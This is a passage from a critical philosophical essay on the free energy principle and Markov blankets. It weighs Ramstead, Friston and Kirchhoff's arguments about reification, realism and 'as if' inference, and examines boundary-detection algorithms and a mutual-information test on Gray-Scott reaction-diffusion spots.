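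Optimality in Jaynes's sense also depends on the information supplied. Maximum entropy gives the gambler a way to use the average of 4.5, but no way to check whether the average is right or whether some other fact about the die matters more. Ramstead and colleagues accept this too, saying that the specific model a scientist writes down does "most of the heavy lifting" and that finding its form is often far from trivial. They add that if the constraints are poor, the resulting model may not be optimal, and that one can hold "an optimal map for the wrong territory".

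For example, suppose a scientist believes that food is nearby 90 per cent of the time when a bacterium's receptors are in a certain state, but the true figure is 50 per cent. The calculation will return 90 per cent, which is optimal given what the scientist supplied but still wrong. It therefore seems misleading to call the principle the optimal model of any such system. The argument supports only the claim that the principle, correctly stated, is a consistent way to draw conclusions from a model that the scientist has to provide.

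Sakthivadivel also warns against reading too much into shared mathematics. In discussing a related comparison with field theories in physics, Sakthivadivel writes that such an equivalence is "an identification of structures and not necessarily of interpretations". Likewise, an observer and a particle can both appear in a maximum entropy calculation without being the same kind of modeller.

The two arguments are also in tension. The first depends on keeping map and territory apart, but in presenting the second, Ramstead and colleagues say that the duality blurs the distinction and that the two are "simply dual perspectives". The duality seems to show only that the roles can swap. Two photographers can take pictures of each other, but this doesn't blur the difference between a photographer and a photograph.

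### Falsifiability and real mistakes

Ramstead and colleagues hold that the free energy principle can't be falsified directly because it is a mathematical structure with no empirical content. They compare trying to falsify it to trying to falsify calculus. In their view, experiments can falsify only specific models built with the principle. They cite work by Andrews, who in *The math is not the territory* (2021) distinguishes the principle, as a modelling language or framework, from "FEP models".

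This is a reasonable reply to anyone who complains that the principle makes no predictions. But if the principle has no empirical content, it cannot by itself establish that a particular organism has a model of its surroundings, or where that organism's boundary lies. Those claims have to come from specific models, which can be wrong.

Ramstead and colleagues accept that people sometimes confuse map and territory. They define the territory as the generative model and the map as the recognition model, and say that people commit the fallacy when they mistake their recognition model for the true generative model. In their example from statistics, a researcher draws a false conclusion because a significance test used the wrong kind of null hypothesis. In their examples from psychiatry, a person who hallucinates infers that something is there when it is not, and a person with a neglect syndrome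 fails to register something that is there.

These are real errors, but they differ from the one that Bruineberg and colleagues described. Someone who hallucinates a dog has a false belief about the room, whereas someone who reifies a model may have an excellent model and make the mistake of assuming that one of its parts must exist in the thing modelled.

Ramstead and colleagues come closer to acknowledging this in their 2024 paper. They repeat the first argument and keep the claim about ultimate limits on models, but leave out the maximum entropy derivation. They also say that models built with the free energy principle "run the risk of reification" like any others. They conclude that applying the principle does not necessarily reify anything, although reification "remains possible in principle".

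## What the defense leaves of the claim about real agents

The claim that organisms infer what lies beyond their boundaries implies both that the boundaries exist and that the inference happens. Ramstead's position on inference has been fairly steady since 2021, but his position on boundaries has shifted.

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, wrote that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "are ontological". They used Markov blankets to answer traditionally metaphysical questions, such as what it is for a thing to exist. They said that a system's own dynamics produce its blanket, and that they were therefore in a sense "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". They did not think there was a single correct boundary. A cell, a brain, and an organism together with its niche can each have a boundary, and which of these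 matters most depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

In the 2021 commentary, Ramstead said the critics had misunderstood this "formal ontology", which he traced to another of his 2019 papers. He now described it as an instrumentalist attempt to build scientific models of boundaries, and said researchers can test these models against data and improve them.

Both descriptions reject setting boundaries a priori. But if organisms carve out their own boundaries, then an analysis can get a boundary wrong even when it is useful, which is not how an instrumentalist thinks about models. Taking the word "ontological" literally was hardly a misreading, though Ramstead was entitled to change his mind or to disagree with his 2019 co-authors, one of whom, Michael Kirchhoff, defends realism.

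In their 2022 paper, Ramstead and colleagues keep to the "as if" reading of inference, on which a particle need not literally infer anything. They add in a footnote that one can defend "stronger, increasingly literal versions" of the position, and cite work by the philosopher Alex Kiefer, but they do not endorse those versions there. In their 2024 paper, they call inference a "useful explanatory fiction". They reason that nobody can observe internal states, so modellers may tell any story about them that the observable evidence supports well enough. But the same evidence could support several incompatible stories well enough.

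Most of these statements are consistent with one another if things really are separable from their surroundings, but any particular blanket is only a useful way to model that separation. Accepting this view means giving up the 2019 idea that the mathematics lets organisms reveal their own boundaries.

### Realism without literal truth

Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson (2025), in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, think this retreat to instrumentalism is unnecessary. They define the literalist fallacy as concluding that instrumentalism is true because the parts of a model do not literally match the parts of the system. Realists have long accepted models that are approximate or only partly true. For example, no real engine is a perfectly reversible Carnot engine, but physicists still learn something about real engines from the model. A Markov blanket could be an idealised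 picture of a real boundary in the same way. This gives proponents a third option besides treating the blanket as an innocuous statistical tool or a literal boundary.

Kirchhoff and colleagues accuse a 2020 paper by Ramstead, Friston and Inês Hipólito of the fallacy because it treated the view that models are "true enough" without being literally true as a form of instrumentalism, when many realists would accept that view. They also find it incoherent for the paper to call its position both instrumentalist and a "nuanced realism". These criticisms seem fair, but they apply less clearly to the 2021 commentary. There Ramstead argued only that the principle does not commit anyone to realism, which could be true however one defines realism.

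Kirchhoff and colleagues bring the same charge against Bruineberg and colleagues, but it fits poorly here. In the published target article, Bruineberg and colleagues treat realism and literalism as separate positions and ask realists to supply an argument, without inferring that there can't be one.

Realists also need to say how far the idealisation is from the truth. Engineers can measure how far an engine falls short of Carnot's limit. For a blanket, the corresponding measurement is how much the inside and outside still depend on each other once the state of the boundary is known. Robertson and colleagues instead point to the success of models of eye movements as initial evidence for realism. That success may support realism about those models, but a model can predict where someone will look next without establishing where the boundary between that person and the environment lies.

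### What "as if" means

Friston takes a different view in *The Physics of 'As If'*, a commentary on a 2025 book by Kirchhoff. He writes that when a brain is described in the literature as behaving "as if" it were making inferences, the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence. Roughly, internal states tend to drift towards less surprising values. When the recognition model is exact, this drift also lowers free energy, so the same motion can be described as physics or as inference.

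Friston adds that such a description can be exact at a suitable scale. He says an astronomer can describe the moon's motion "with no approximation" by treating it as a sphere with a position and a velocity, although someone planning a landing would need to know about the craters.

Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, replies that the description is exact only if one first places the moon in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's law of equal heights, which says that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped track reaches the same height on the other. Real balls stop lower because of friction and air resistance. Kirchhoff offers the comparison in defence of the principle, since idealised laws are respectable science.

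Kirchhoff has the better argument in this exchange. Friston's equivalence holds between two ways of writing the same equations, and rewriting an equation cannot make it a more accurate description of a brain. The equivalence is also a problem for anyone who wants to show that brains really infer, because if both descriptions predict the same motion, observing that motion gives no reason to prefer the one that mentions inference.

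### The engine regulator

The Watt governor has two weighted arms that spin with a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. Because the angle of the arms varies with the engine's speed, we can describe the arms as estimating the speed and the valve as acting on that estimate.

In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) say that the governor is best thought of as *being* a model of its environment from an outside observer's perspective, rather than *having* one. They say that a nervous system has a model if it implements a generative model of its sensory input and uses that model to make inferences. They regard the difference as one of degree and suggest that it may bear on imagination, voluntary action and perhaps consciousness.

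They also propose a test. The hypothesis that a system has a model is warranted if it leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. The mathematical equivalence alone is not enough to pass this test. The governor seems to fail, because the mechanics of the arms and valve already explain what it does. An animal might pass if, for example, the hypothesis correctly predicted that the animal would react when an expected sound did not come.

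In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) look for the difference between agents and other systems in how a system maintains itself. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. But a cell regenerates the structures that keep it going, while a thermostat gets its purpose from a designer or user. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve the word "agency" for systems that also adjust how they interact with their environment in light of possible futures. On this account the governor is not an agent, because it doesn't rebuild its arms or anticipate changes in speed.

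These criteria are provisional, and some cases will be hard to classify. But the criteria depend on facts about self-repair and anticipation that a Markov blanket does not supply, and López-Díaz and Gershenson treat blankets only as "derived modeling tools". This is compatible with the 2019 paper by Ramstead and colleagues, which says that the free energy principle does not, on its own, explain the processes that constitute living systems.

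### Memory and momentary blankets

Even the weaker claim, that real things have Markov blankets, faces a difficulty. Most of the weakly coupled linear systems that Miguel Aguilera and colleagues (2022) studied have no steady-state blanket, and neither does the four-variable counterexample. Such a blanket requires a special, sparse pattern of coupling.

Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl argued in one of the 2022 commentaries that agents are often the wrong place to look for steady-state blankets, because such blankets rule out memory. Suppose food is equally likely to be present or absent, and an animal sniffs twice, with each sniff independently having an 80 per cent chance of being correct. If the second sniff indicates food, the probability of food is 80 per cent. If the animal remembers that the first sniff also indicated food, the probability rises to about 94 per cent.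 If it remembers that the first sniff indicated no food, the probability falls to 50 per cent.

The memory therefore carries information about the food that the current sensation lacks, and a steady-state blanket does not allow this. It would be odd to base a theory of how agents make inferences on a condition that rules out useful memories.

Path blankets avoid this problem because the boundary's history includes both sniffs. Beck and Ramstead (2025) adopt path blankets in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. They concede that systems with path blankets do not generally have steady-state blankets, and say that the approximate steady-state blankets researchers usually look for are "rarely realized".

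A path blanket does not always follow when inside and outside do not directly influence each other. Beck and Ramstead say it does, because a known boundary history acts as a fixed external force on two separate systems. But suppose separate coin tosses set the inside and the outside to +1 or −1, and the boundary's next value is their sum. If that value is known to be 0, the inside and outside must have had opposite values, so learning one reveals the other.

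Friston's older coupling rule, under which the outside drives only sensory states and the inside drives only active states, avoids this problem. If the sources of noise are also separate and the starting conditions are suitable, a path blanket follows. But Beck and Ramstead's general equations let both sides drive the same boundary variable.

### Finding boundaries in data

Beck and Ramstead's main contribution is an algorithm that finds boundaries in measurements of many small components over time. For a single object, it works roughly as follows:

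1. The algorithm gives each component a label at each moment: object, boundary or environment. Labels can change over time, but a component cannot pass directly from object to environment or back.
2. It summarises the behaviour of each group with a few variables, and allows no direct influence between the object's variables and the environment's.
3. It alternates between revising the labels and revising the summaries, then updates its estimates of the rules that govern both.
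4. Its Bayesian method favours simple accounts of the whole system. Beck and Ramstead run it at least ten times and report the run with the best score.

Because the labels can move, the algorithm can follow things that exchange matter with their surroundings. In one test, with a simulated flame travelling along a fuse, the algorithm usually labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. This is an advance, because critics had cited flames as a counterexample to the blanket approach. But the environment's variables tracked the flame's position better than the flame's own variables did, which is odd for a theory in which the inside tracks the outside.

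The algorithm found two common solutions for Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. In one, the moving balls were the object, the still balls were the environment, and the boundary appeared only briefly during collisions. In the other, the still balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other.

The third test was the Lorenz attractor, in which a single point moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labeled the point "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "boundary" in between. The last test simulated particles gathering into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five, including separate ones for early and late forms of the membrane and nucleus.

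This partly answers the complaint that modellers choose the boundary. In the primordial soup simulation, Friston chose the threshold and the number of internal particles by hand, whereas here the data and a general preference for simplicity determine the labels. But the modeller still chooses what to measure, how many objects to allow and what kind of dynamics to fit. Some runs on the fuse labelled the burned part as the object, and the cradle has two reasonable solutions. As Bruineberg and colleagues argued, model selection favours a boundary relative to a particular dataset.

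Beck and Ramstead largely accept this. They write that a Markov blanket merely "indicates a possible partitioning" of a system into two parts. Every component has a blanket at every moment, so they have to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself" (the free energy principle) and add a rule that favours simple descriptions. They also deny that the resulting labels have metaphysical significance, although elsewhere in the paper they say that the principle represents boundaries as "not fictive". In their view, good labels help with prediction and data compression. The current algorithm's labels have not yet passed this test. Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that nobody can rely on the algorithm for prediction, because it assumes linear dynamics and treats changes in the labels as independent of the larger system.

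### A test on chemical spots

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, measured how much dependence between inside and outside remains after accounting for the boundary. The Gray–Scott model simulates two chemicals that react and diffuse across a surface. One fuels the reaction and the other promotes its own production. In the right conditions, the second forms spots that grow, divide, compete for fuel and die.

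Pearson took about 96,000 observations of individual spots and compared the concentration of the second chemical in each spot's core with that in a ring just outside it. The measure of dependence is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other.

| What is known about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
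| Net flow of each chemical across it | 0.130 |
| Concentration of each chemical at it | 0.061 |

For normally distributed variables, these figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.37, 0.48 and 0.34. A perfect blanket would reduce the figure to zero, but knowing the flow (flux) raised it by 73 per cent.

The reason is that flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side. Even if the two concentrations vary independently, an observer who knows that the inside is 0.1 higher than the outside can infer from an inside reading of 0.3 that the outside is at 0.2. Flux is what statisticians call a collider, a variable with two causes, and knowing its value makes the causes informative about each other. This also happened with the house alarm, where ruling out a power surge made movement more likely.

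The flux result is therefore better evidence about flux than about the spots. Boundary concentration is a fairer candidate for a blanket because it is a state of the system, whereas flux is a comparison between the boundary's two sides. Yet conditioning on boundary concentration removed only about a fifth of the dependence between inside and outside. Pearson reduced the inside and the outside to one number each, but this cannot explain the failure. For a fixed division of space, such summaries can hide dependence but not create it. A richer description of the boundary might still remove more of the dependence.

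A thick boundary did work. Pearson used a band of the surrounding chemicals as the boundary and measured the dependence between the spot's core and whatever lay beyond the band. With flux alone, the dependence by this measure was 0.173 nats. Adding a band 16 pixels wide reduced it to 0.032, and a band 24 pixels wide, slightly more than a spot's radius, to roughly zero.

This supports Friston's expectation that short-range interactions produce blankets. But Pearson repeated the test on discs of the same size where there were no spots, and a band of only 16 pixels was enough to screen them. So a blanket of this kind does not distinguish a spot from an empty patch of the same chemicals, much as Bruineberg and colleagues feared.

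Pearson's test bears most directly on steady-state blankets, because it uses the state of each spot at a single moment. The match is still imperfect because the simulation has no random noise, while Friston's theory assumes some. The leftover dependence at a boundary does not rule out a path blanket, just as the animal's memory of its first sniff did not. Recording flux for longer might not help test for one, because every reading would still depend on both sides. A history of concentrations in a boundary with separate inner and outer layers would be a better test, provided the inside drove only the inner layer and the outside drove only the outer one.

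Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, using a simple statistical model of how the outside relates to the flux. Averaged over 689 divisions, the free energy rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as Pearson had originally hypothesised. But almost all of the free energy was the surprisal of the flux, and nothing in the simulation's equations corresponds to a belief. Pearson concludes that the pattern is no evidence that the spots were inferring anything, because one could calculate the same free energy whether or not they were.
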